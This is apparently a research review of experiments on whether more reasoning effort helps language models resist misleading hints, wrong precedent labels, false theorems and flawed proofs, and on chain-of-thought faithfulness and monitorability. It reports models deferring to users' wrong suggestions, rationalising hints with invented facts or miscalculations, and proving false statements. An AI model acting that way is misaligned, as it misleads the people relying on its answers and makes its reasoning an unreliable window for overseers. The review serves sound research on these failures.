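The six models are old; GPT-3.5 dates from the early days of ChatGPT, and the newest, o3-mini, came out in early 2025. Only o3-mini learned in training to reason at length before it answers, and it does this even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. For the other five, "with reasoning" means a few visible steps written when the prompt asks for them. So none of the six comparisons is quite the same as turning thinking on or off in a current model.

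If reasoning protects a model by letting it check the hint, it should help most on questions the model can solve. Feng and colleagues conclude that it does, but their figures for the user's hint are mixed. For all five models that benefited, reasoning reduced the rate by more percentage points on questions they had originally got wrong. For GPT-3.5, the reduction was 8 points on questions it had got right and 35 points on the others. This difference is partly because the rates on questions the models had got wrong were higher to start with. Proportionally, only Qwen and o3-mini clearly benefited more on questions they had got right.

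One explanation is that reasoning gives the model its own answer to weigh against the hint. This would make the model less likely to defer to the hint, even when its own answer is wrong. It would protect the model less than checking the hint would, because the model can reject the hint without noticing anything wrong with it.

The same data show signs of rationalisation. In some cases where the model followed the hint, Feng and colleagues found that its written reasoning supported the hint with miscalculations, contradictions or invented facts. A model can evidently use its reasoning steps to defend a hint as well as to test it, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the extra steps seem to have done more harm than good.

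### Eight ways to change the length of reasoning

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of output lengths than a comparison of reasoning with no reasoning. It applied eight methods to one small model, Qwen3-4B, four that shorten its output and four that lengthen it. The prompts contained misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion or a tick beside a wrong option, but mostly gave no argument for the suggested answer.

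Yang and colleagues correlated each method's average output length with other measures. Methods with longer outputs tended to have higher accuracy (r = 0.78), less switching to the wrong answer in the cue (r = −0.53) and more frequent mention of the cue (r = 0.63). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The middle result bears most directly on whether low effort makes models easier to mislead, but it is the weakest of the three. A correlation across eight points must exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. By the standard formula, the 95% interval around −0.53 runs from about −0.90 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong protective effect of length to a slight harmful one.

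The methods differ in much more than length:

- One of them skips the trace with a dummy text, as Ma and colleagues did.
- Two ask for brevity in the prompt, by requesting terse notes or naming a token budget.
- One trains the model to write shorter traces, which changes the model itself.
- One samples several answers and takes a majority vote.
- One has the model criticise its draft and revise it.
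- The last two insert instructions into the trace, in a short and a long version.

A majority vote removes some random errors, so it can reduce switching even if no single trace gets better. Asking for criticism directs the model to look for mistakes, which could matter more than the number of tokens it uses to do so. Because four methods are meant to produce short output and four to produce long output, the eight points may be little more than a comparison of two groups. Any difference between the groups, in length or otherwise, would then produce a correlation.

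Length also correlates more strongly with accuracy than with switching, so the longer methods may simply make Qwen3-4B better at the questions without making it more resistant to cues in particular.

The link between length and mention of the cue is also partly to be expected, because a longer text has more room to mention anything. Yang and colleagues counted a mention whether or not the model changed its answer, so their measure includes both responses that reject the cue ("the user suggests B, but that can't be right") and responses that follow it ("the user suggests B, so B").

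In their comparison of six models, they also found that a cue can change how much a model reasons. After a misleading cue, average output became shorter in the three smallest models, including Qwen3-4B, and longer in the three larger ones. They suggest that small models use the cue as a shortcut while larger ones check it. If so, some traces are short because the model has already accepted the answer. Short traces would then correlate with acceptance even if reducing effort had no effect on acceptance.

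### Past decisions as implied arguments

Earlier decisions can also act as a justification, since they imply that similar cases deserve the same treatment. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to approve or deny refunds and insurance claims under written rules. The prompt included three past cases that were close copies of the new request, each with a recorded decision.

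One request was for a refund on a Steam game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had since removed a mode that the store page advertised. The rules guarantee a refund only for less than two hours of play and leave other requests to discretion. With thinking off, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the three past cases were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve", citing the similar cases as a reason. One of those cases involved a banned account, for which the rules exclude a refund, so its "approve" label was wrong.

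Yao and colleagues measured the label effect, which is the rise in approval when the recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve". In a separate run on 34 requests under invented policies, the effect was 55.1 points with thinking off and 37.5 with thinking on, a difference of 17.6 points (95% interval 5.9 to 28.1). This is clearer evidence that thinking helps than the correlations on Qwen3-4B, because it compares one model on the same requests with thinking on and off.

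However, turning thinking on also lowered approval when there were no past cases, from 54.4% to 25.0%. The requests were chosen because DeepSeek, with thinking off, had approved each of them on some tries and denied it on others. With thinking on, it probably decided many of them more consistently, which would make those decisions harder to change.

Results from another model suggest that this could matter a great deal. On a different set of requests, GPT-5.6 Luna had a label effect of 27.2 points where it had made the same decision in all six tries without past cases, and 45.0 points where its decisions had varied. That difference is about as large as the one between thinking on and off. Thinking may therefore reduce the influence of a wrong precedent by making the model's own decision more settled, without making the model better at judging precedents.

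The reason may not matter much to a company that uses such a system, because fewer wrong labels get through either way. But 37.5 points is a large effect, given that the model could have checked the labels against the written rules and had a budget of 16,000 tokens to do so in this run.

### Long traces and false theorems

If more reasoning protects a model, it might accept fewer errors when its reasoning traces are long than when they are short. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *Talked Out of the Truth*, using five models that answer questions about images. They kept the questions that each model got right, then had the user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as a flat statement or an appeal to authority. When the flat statement came in the same prompt as the question, models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average.

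The length of the trace was not consistently related to whether the model gave in. The correlations were weak, and their direction varied between models and types of pressure.

This is poor evidence that effort makes no difference, because Islam and colleagues didn't vary effort within a model. The length of a trace depended on chance and on the question, and the questions ranged from reading clocks to competition mathematics. Length therefore partly reflects the type of task, and differences in difficulty could have hidden a real benefit of reasoning.

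They also tested whether the contents of the trace mattered. Using three of the models, they took cases where the model had given in to every type of pressure and replaced its trace with the correct one it had written before the user objected. The wrong suggestion stayed in the prompt. This corrected 79.2% of the misled answers on mathematical questions, but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. A good trace can therefore protect the model from a wrong suggestion when the answer takes several steps to derive, but under pressure the model often writes a bad one.

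Even the highest effort setting does not prevent this. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements and asked ten models to prove them, so the prompt supplied the false conclusion and the model had to write the justification. One original problem asks for every function on a certain set of large integers that satisfies a given equation. The altered version asks for a proof that a non-zero function satisfies it, although none does.

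Every model ran with its maximum reasoning budget. GPT-5 did best but still offered a proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. A large budget is therefore not enough to prevent this error, at least for models from 2025 on very hard problems. Because effort was constant, the experiment didn't test whether the models would have done worse with less of it.

Petrov and colleagues also checked whether each model could prove the original, true statement. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 21.5% of those it could solve and 47.7% of those it couldn't. We would expect this on the checking view, because a model that can work out the truth has something to compare the false statement with. But being able to solve the problem hardly helped GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted the false version of 42.4% of the problems it could solve and 43.2% of those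 it couldn't.

GPT-OSS-120B may have treated the instruction to prove the statement as a guarantee that it was true. If so, it could have found the error but did not check for it, and a larger budget would not have changed that. The split may also be inaccurate, because a small model judged the original proofs and sometimes misjudges them.

### Why arguments may respond differently to effort

In Feng and colleagues' experiment, reasoning substantially protected five of six models against bare hints, but in Avena and colleagues' experiment it gave no clear protection against suggestions. The models and questions were very different, which may fully explain the difference in results. Still, there is good reason to expect reasoning effort to affect models' responses to hints and to full arguments differently.

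A bare hint, such as the claim that the contestant should switch doors, includes no reasoning to check, so a model can test it only by solving the puzzle itself. Extra effort should then help about as much as it does on the puzzle without a hint. Once the model has reached a different answer, its only reason to accept the hint is deference to whoever gave it.

The model can check a full argument with less effort by going through it line by line and looking for a mistake. This works well if the mistake is a wrong sum, because the model can find it without solving the problem. A little effort might therefore protect the model better against a full argument than against a bare hint.

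Rereading an argument line by line can make a model more confident in a wrong answer if the argument leaves out a premise. In the golden-sheep puzzle, the case for switching depends on an unstated assumption about what the host would have done, but a model could check each sentence several times and find that it looks true. It would do better to put the argument aside and work out the three cases from scratch. That is harder once the model has read the argument and adopted its framing, and on a small budget it may have few tokens left.

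So the effect of effort on full arguments should depend on the type of error. As effort falls, acceptance might rise steeply for arguments with a wrong sum, but stay flat or even fall for arguments with a missing premise. An average over both could easily show no clear benefit from reasoning, even if reasoning helps a lot with wrong sums.

The probability experiment gives this account only limited support. It included bare answers as well as arguments, and Avena and colleagues don't report that thinking helped against the bare answers either. But the bare answers lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, so there was little loss for thinking to prevent.

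None of these experiments combines several levels of effort with full written justifications. A new experiment could present each problem alone, with a wrong answer, and with an argument for that same wrong answer, each at low, medium and high effort. If extra effort reduced the loss of accuracy equally for the bare answer and the argument, the model would probably be solving the problem itself in both cases. If extra effort helped only with the bare answer, the model would seem to be relying on the argument instead of working out its own solution.

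## Experiments that ask the model to judge reasoning

In these experiments, the model receives a problem and someone else's written solution, and judges whether the solution is correct. In some, it also marks every step or identifies the first wrong one. The model has no earlier answer of its own to defend, and the prompt indicates that the solution may contain an error, which a user's mistaken opinion does not. Reasoning should therefore help models catch errors here if it helps in any setting.

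### How a grader passes a wrong proof

Most proofs have a recognisable outline, with a definition, a lemma, a split into cases and a conclusion. A grader can compare this outline with valid proofs it has seen, which takes little work. Checking whether each step follows takes much more work, because the grader may have to redo calculations or supply the cases that the writer skipped.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two proofs that passed because their outlines looked right. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general identity but proved it for only one input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 announced a proof by cases but dealt with only one case. The grader, a public model called Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both steps, which human experts had rejected.

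In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to filter out incomplete solutions. In a check of 200 solutions, the filter wrongly passed ten and wrongly rejected three. It tended to pass solutions that lacked a key step when the approach looked promising.

Tone may also matter, at least to people. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned explanations a hedged, neutral or confident wording. Human readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures include both sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may also have reduced false alarms.

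### Grading whole proofs

In Grayzel's experiment, models graded proofs of olympiad problems with a correct solution beside them. Agreement is the share of proofs on which the model's pass or fail matched a human expert's:

| Grader | Effort | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | minimal | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | xhigh | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | default, about 2,400 tokens | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high, about 10,400 tokens | 0.84 |

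The two models graded different samples of 200 proofs. Most proofs in both samples were wrong, so a grader that failed every proof without reading it would score 0.715 on Gemini's sample and about 0.685 on GPT-OSS-120B's. The second figure is an estimate based on the pass counts that Grayzel gives for the rest of the benchmark. At minimal effort, GPT-OSS-120B did hardly better than such a grader.

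An agreement of 0.72 at minimal effort doesn't establish that the model accepted more wrong proofs. It means the model made 56 mistakes. Its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 56 were correct proofs it rejected, to 41%, if all were wrong proofs it accepted. Grayzel doesn't break down the mistakes at minimal effort, so the 12-point gain could in principle be a gain in accepting correct proofs.

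For Gemini, the published scores are enough to work out the two kinds of mistake:

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wrong proofs passed, of 143 | Right proofs failed, of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort | 29 | 3 |
| High effort | 26 | 6 |

Agreement was identical in the two runs, but Gemini's grading became slightly stricter. Ten verdicts changed, and the totals imply that eight went from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. False acceptance fell from 20% to 18%, while rejection of correct proofs rose from 5% to 11%. Discrimination (d′) fell from about 2.5 to 2.2. An eight-to-two split is weak evidence, though, and some verdicts would probably have changed even if Gemini had graded the proofs twice at the same setting.

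Grayzel concludes that effort matters for some models and not for others, but I doubt the data require that conclusion. Gemini already had about 2,400 tokens per proof at its lower setting, while GPT-OSS-120B presumably had far fewer at minimal effort. Extra tokens could help both models a lot at first and then very little, with the experiment testing the two models at different points on the same curve.

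The grading scale also limits what more thinking can achieve. Graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 as the pass mark, while the human experts also gave scores in between. A grader that correctly judges that a proof deserves 4 or 5 has to round the score to 1 or 6. Grayzel also tried a rule that passed a proof only if three cheap models all passed it. Of the 45 proofs this rule wrongly passed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5.

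When correct proofs are rare, a model can agree with the correct grades on most proofs even if most of the proofs it passes are wrong. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 in its high thinking mode graded 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 proofs had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, an agreement of 85%, but a user who kept only the proofs it passed would have kept seven incorrect proofs.

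### Marking every step

Pandit and colleagues tested three levels of reasoning effort on a finer task, judging solutions step by step. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. Grading models then marked the same steps.

The score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of right steps accepted (R) and the share of wrong steps rejected (W). It equals 2RW ÷ (R + W), so a grader that accepts every step scores zero.

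| Grader | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | about 76.4 | 85.8 |

The low-effort figure for GPT-5 follows from the 12.3% relative improvement that Pandit and colleagues report.

The high-effort results include both the F1 score and the plain average of the two shares (right steps accepted and wrong steps rejected), so each share can be calculated. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 94% of right steps and 38% of wrong ones. The low-effort results include only the F1 score, which was 61.5. If the model still accepted at least 85% of right steps, it accepted between 52% and 56% of wrong ones. False acceptance would then be 14 to 18 percentage points higher at low effort.

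The assumption could be wrong, since a model that rejected more right steps could get the same score. But the general pattern in the benchmark makes the assumption likely. As graders get weaker, the share of right steps they accept rises towards 100% and the share of wrong steps they reject falls towards zero, so poor graders approve nearly everything.

This supports the checking view better than the experiments with misleading opinions do. But steps in the same solution depend on each other, so one missed error can add several false acceptances. The sample is therefore better treated as 200 solutions than as 1,860 independent steps.

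Pandit and colleagues also tried to replace long reasoning with several short attempts. They drew 32 low-effort verdicts per solution from GPT-OSS-20B and took majority votes among 4 to 16 of them. The majority votes were hardly better than a single verdict. The researchers suggest that checking a proof requires sequential reasoning, which repeated short attempts can't replace.

Another, simpler reason is that a majority vote removes only occasional mistakes. If the model misses an error in most of its attempts, the majority misses it as well. A rule that rejects a proof after a single objection can still catch the error. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B three times on the same proofs and required all three runs to pass, agreement rose from an average of 0.851 to 0.888.

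### More effort at the top of the scale

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two highest reasoning-effort settings of GPT-5.5. The model judged 888 proofs of university-level theorems without a correct solution to compare them with. The proofs were unusually deceptive because Kong and colleagues had kept those on which a smaller model gave conflicting verdicts. GPT-5.5 also wrote its own proofs, and an automatic grader trained on expert annotations scored them.

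| GPT-5.5 | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| Score for its own undergraduate proofs | 53.3 | 64.5 |
| Score for its own doctoral-level proofs | 46.1 | 48.9 |

More effort improved GPT-5.5's writing of undergraduate proofs but barely changed its grading. The extra tokens evidently helped with writing proofs, so the grading result can't be due to an effort setting that had no effect. The result is consistent with grading performance levelling off at high effort, which may also explain Gemini's result.

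The third row shows that a correct rejection doesn't always mean the model found the error. At xhigh effort, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an analysis that didn't match the experts', because the model had objected to the wrong thing or missed the fatal flaw. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar gap for proofs about equations, where models were much better at verifying sound reasoning than at diagnosing flawed reasoning.

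High reasoning effort didn't prevent lenient grading either. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better undergraduate proofs than any other model in the comparison except GPT-5.5 at xhigh, but as a grader it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 51% of them, compared with about a fifth of the wrong proofs in Grayzel's sample. The mathematics was harder here and the proofs were more deceptive, but the lack of a reference solution probably also explains part of the gap. A grader that has a correct solution can spot a missing step by comparison, so it needs to reason less.

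On the 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both the proof-writing and proof-judging tasks, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 across eleven models). They also tended to accept fewer valid ones (a correlation of −0.49).

### Choosing the better of two answers

A grader that must choose between two answers can't improve its score by approving more or less often, so any gain reflects better discrimination. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models this way, with thinking on and off. The pairs came from RewardBench, a public collection in which one answer to each request is known to be better. Each pair appeared in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first answer. The largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, chose the better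 answer this often:

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Thinking helped most when the difference between the answers took work to find, as the checking view predicts. But the model also has to be capable enough to benefit. Thinking raised the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) from 51.5% to 70.3% on reasoning, but left it below chance (50%) on difficult chat.

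The same experiment tested whether length sways a grader. Another model padded the worse answer in each pair, and Jayarao and colleagues measured consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. Consistency was 73.9% with thinking off and 83.5% with thinking on.

The consistency scores don't measure whether the grader chose correctly. A grader counts as consistent if it chooses the worse answer both before and after the padding, and as inconsistent if it corrects that mistake. Since only the worse answer grew longer, most changes were probably from the better answer to the worse one, but the scores don't show how many.

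Part of the advantage may also be that a thinking model changes its mind less often about anything. In a separate test, Jayarao and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. Set beside the results for padding, it gives a rough control:

| Consistency | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat, padded answer | 59.5% | 71.9% |
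| Difficult chat, irrelevant sentence | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Reasoning, padded answer | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Reasoning, irrelevant sentence | 84.4% | 96.6% |

On reasoning questions, padding disturbed the non-thinking model no more than an irrelevant sentence about dogs did, so thinking seems to have made the model steadier in general there. On difficult chat questions, padding did much more harm than the irrelevant sentence, and thinking reduced some of that harm. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests used somewhat different questions.

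### Missing premises are the hardest to catch

None of these experiments measures how the benefit of higher effort varies with the type of error, and some errors are much easier to catch than others. In Kong and colleagues' test, 66% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted at xhigh effort had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and circular arguments, and 22% had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments.

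Park and colleagues controlled the type of error directly. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images, wrote step-by-step moral judgments about 400 pictured situations. After people had confirmed that the explanations were sound, Park and colleagues damaged them in one of three ways:

- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they reversed the claim in such a sentence, so that it clashed with the rest.
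- For an invented detail, they added something that appeared in neither the image nor the text.

Park and colleagues asked 800 people to each read one explanation and say whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also had a model grade such explanations under three prompts. One asked the same general question, another defined the three types of error, and the last also told the model to check for a missing premise.

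| Who judged | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, general question | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Model, general question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Model, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, told to check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

With the general question, the model caught omissions only slightly more often than it raised false alarms (d′ of about 0.35). Adding the definitions raised d′ to about 1.65 without increasing false alarms. With the last prompt, the model caught a further 11 percentage points of omissions, but it also objected to half of the sound explanations. d′ fell to about 1.3, so the last prompt mostly made the model more willing to object, whether or not the explanation was sound.

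In a wider comparison, all six models were also weakest at catching omissions, finding between 30% and 68% of them. (The paper is inconsistent about which prompt those models received.) Repeated attempts didn't help much. In a further test, the grader judged each explanation five times. It caught every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions on all five attempts.

Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to spot an omission they have to work out what the conclusion requires and notice that it is missing. The golden-sheep argument has this second flaw. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some deleted premises may have been so obvious that readers filled them in. A reader who did that was not really fooled.

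Human readers also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. They reported errors in 4% of sound explanations when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and in 27% when it didn't. For explanations with omissions, the rates were 31% and 48%. Readers are presumably least likely to scrutinize a plausible but wrong justification when they already favor its conclusion.

### A better question or more effort

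Park and colleagues kept effort fixed, so their experiment can't say whether more thinking would have caught the omissions under the general question. The definitions gained 48 points. Nothing in the comparisons of effort comes close to that, but those comparisons used other tasks. Two experiments changed both the question and the effort for the same models, though never in combination:

| Grader and task | Gain from a better question | Gain from more effort |
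|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, safety | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, difficult chat | 8.8 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, olympiad steps | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad steps | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5, olympiad steps | 5.9 | about 9.4 |

The Qwen3-4B row comes from Jayarao and colleagues, whose better question was a rubric listing what a good answer must do, and who increased effort by turning thinking on. The other rows come from Pandit and colleagues, whose better question asked the model to mark every step instead of finding the first mistake. They scored the effect of the better question by whether the model located the first mistake, but scored the effect of more effort on all steps, so the two columns are only loosely comparable.

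The rubric helped more than thinking on safety tasks, where the difficulty is knowing what the policy counts as a good refusal. A model can't work out by thinking longer that a particular developer penalises hedging. On reasoning tasks, where the standard is clear but the work is long, thinking helped a great deal and the rubric hardly helped. Asking the model to mark every step is partly like giving it a rubric and partly like having it think, since it changes the question and also makes the model look at each line. It can also lower scores, as it did for Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

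Users can ask the model about a specific error, such as a missing premise, only if they know to look for it, and a plausible but wrong justification often raises no suspicion. Increasing the model's reasoning effort doesn't require anyone to suspect an error first.

Higher reasoning effort and more pointed prompts can both help models catch bad justifications, but they can also lead to more false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a legal citation supports the claim it follows. High effort improved GPT-5.4's detection of bad citations in legal briefs by 18 points, to 82.0%, but the model also wrongly flagged 14.4% of good ones. A more pointed prompt also improved detection, but increased false alarms by 1.0 to 24.7 points.

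### A habit of saying yes

Models accept some false claims because of a general tendency to agree, which has little to do with how hard the error is to find. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports 4,800 judgments by eight models on whether statements were true. Reasoning models had a weaker bias toward answering "true" than other models did, but a stronger one than people. The study compared different models, so differences in training could explain the result as well as reasoning could.

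*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers two mathematical tasks in which the right response is to object. In one, the model grades solutions that combine text and images. In the other, it is asked to solve a problem that has no solution because its conditions contradict each other. The contradictory problems come from an adapted version of iGSM, a generator that can produce any number of artificial school-level word problems.

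At high effort, GPT-5.2 went along with 36.03% of the contradictory problems. The figure rose to 70.24% when problems that were too hard for it were excluded, so the model went along more often when it had the ability to object. This seems odd, because a model that understands a problem should be better at noticing that it makes no sense. Perhaps the model failed on the hardest problems in ways that didn't count as going along, such as getting lost.

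That result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the checking view, in which the model catches an error whenever it has enough room to reason and enough skill. A model may use its whole reasoning budget to carry out the task without checking whether the task makes sense. The experiment has no low-effort condition, so less thinking might have made the results worse or made no difference.

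Training seems to contribute. The same work found that the habit grew stronger with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model, and with SimPO, another method of training on preferences. Raters presumably prefer answers to objections, and a model that has learned this preference would apply it in a long reasoning trace as easily as in a short one.

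Petrov and colleagues tried better prompts, agent-based methods and further training on the false theorems in *BrokenMath*, and each reduced the number of bogus proofs without eliminating them.

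## Experiments on the reasoning trace and the model's internal states

Cutting a reasoning trace short does the most harm if the model has not yet settled on an answer. On the rationalisation view, the model settles on its answer before the trace begins, so the cut removes only the reasons given for it. On the checking view, the cut can also prevent the model from recovering from an early mistake. The final answer doesn't show when the model reached it, so some researchers edit the trace partway through, and others read the model's internal states while it writes.

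Experimenters can edit a trace in two main ways. They can stop it early and force an answer, which shows how much the missing part would have changed the answer. They can also insert a wrong step, written as though the model had produced it, and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues used early forms of both in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to test whether a model's answers depended on the reasoning it wrote. Outsiders can't write into the traces of most leading commercial models, so the evidence comes from smaller public ones.

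### Wrong steps and swapped conclusions

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited the reasoning traces of six public models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, 198 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and 88 questions about global facts from MMLU.

In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues inserted a step that misstated the answer options, either by moving each option to the next letter or by adding a mistake to the option the trace had chosen. The model then continued the trace, and they scored whether its conclusion matched its response to the step. The model should have kept its original conclusion if it caught the mistake and changed it to fit if it accepted the mistake. On GPQA, the best model's conclusion matched 58% of the time. This score measures faithfulness,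 not acceptance, because a model that accepted every wrong step and drew the matching wrong conclusion would score 100%.

Models that accepted a wrong step near the start were more likely to carry it through to the conclusion, while explicit corrections worked best near the end. Xiong and colleagues suggest that late corrections work better because the model can return to the reasoning already in the trace.

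Their other experiment is closer to a test of acceptance. They let the trace run to its end and then changed its conclusion to a different option. In one version, the new conclusion came with a coherent argument that another model had written for it. The model then either wrote an explanation before its answer, as it normally would, or had to answer at once. So this experiment did vary the room for reasoning, though only after the trace. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the new conclusion:

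| Model | GPQA, explanation first | GPQA, answer at once | MMLU, explanation first | MMLU, answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 19.7% | 39.1% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 27.2% | 33.5% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 54.3% | 60.2% | 73.6% | 67.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 42.8% | 62.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 21.5% | 27.7% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 28.1% | 53.6% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

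On GPQA, all six models adopted the new conclusion more often when they had to answer at once, by 14 percentage points on average. On MMLU, three models adopted it more often and three less often, and the average barely changed. Xiong and colleagues describe the rise as consistent, which is true only of GPQA. The checking view would predict this difference, because a model can work on a science problem while it explains its answer but can't work out a statistic about Tunisia that it doesn't remember.

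These figures don't measure false acceptance, because the original trace was sometimes wrong and the new conclusion sometimes right. The new argument was also unusually easy to reject, because the full original reasoning, which pointed to another answer, appeared directly above it. A user's wrong argument normally comes without such opposing reasoning, so the explanation might give less protection there.

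Forcing an immediate answer had an even larger effect on the smallest models when the new conclusion was a bare assertion. R1-Distill 7B adopted the assertion in 23% of GPQA cases when it wrote an explanation and in 77% when it had to answer immediately. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, adopted the new conclusion much less often, whether it was supported by an argument or only asserted. This resistance seems to protect the model against bad arguments, but it would also make the model keep its own wrong conclusions when the arguments against them were good.

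### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from one

A model might fail to recover from a wrong step because it can't tell that the step is wrong, or because it can tell but doesn't check. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested both abilities on the same material. (This is a different team from the one that compared eight ways to change the length of reasoning.) One of their problems concerns a polynomial p of degree 5, with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for every whole number n from 2 to 7. The task is to find p(8), which is 3/56. They paired each problem with four kinds of unhelpful thought:

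- An uninformative thought rambles about solving the problem and contains nothing specific to it.
- An irrelevant thought works through a different question, such as one about photosynthesis.
- A misdirecting thought solves a slightly altered problem, here p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3.
- An incorrect thought tackles the right problem and makes a mistake, here ending with 1/9.

The incorrect thoughts are the closest to plausible wrong justifications. They came from failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was not one of the models tested.

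In the recognition test, five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters judged whether each thought was helpful. The larger models spotted irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but every model did badly at recognizing incorrect ones, and much worse than at solving the same problems from scratch. The prompt told the models not to solve the problem themselves, which ruled out the most obvious way to check a solution, so their scores probably understate what they could do as ordinary graders.

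In the recovery test, Yang and colleagues placed the thought at the start of the model's own trace and left the trace open so that the model could identify the problem and start again. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by 92% of its original level in the worst case. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the larger models had identified nearly all of them in the other test. A model's ability to identify a bad thought when asked about it therefore does not ensure that it will stop following that thought in the middle of a trace.

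For incorrect thoughts, the gap is much less clear because the models failed at both tasks. So the experiment doesn't show that models identify wrong arguments and follow them anyway.

Yang and colleagues also read 30 traces in which the 70-billion-parameter model had failed to recover from a short irrelevant opening. In 29 of them, the model rechecked its work at least once, but it checked only its current line of reasoning and never detected that it was solving the wrong problem. Such checking would also miss the flaw in the golden-sheep argument.

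They then tried two remedies. An instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted thought raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones. The second remedy may have worked better because those thoughts already reached a final answer, so the model could treat the work as finished unless the extra sentence made it continue.

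This suggests that more reasoning after a wrong argument can recover some of the lost accuracy, although the added sentence, a single prompt to reconsider, also hints that something is wrong. Even with that hint, accuracy on these two kinds of thought reached at most about half of its normal level.

### Checks during the trace

Models also check their work without prompting. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped where this happens. They divided 1,260 traces on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics into small steps, then labelled how each step related to earlier ones, for example as an inference, a check or a correction. People labelled a small sample, and language models labelled the rest.

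The traces of reasoning models contained an average of 19.1 local checks, in which the model questions a step soon after writing it, and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a local check led to an explicit correction, 84% of the replacement steps were correct, compared with 64% of the originals. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%).

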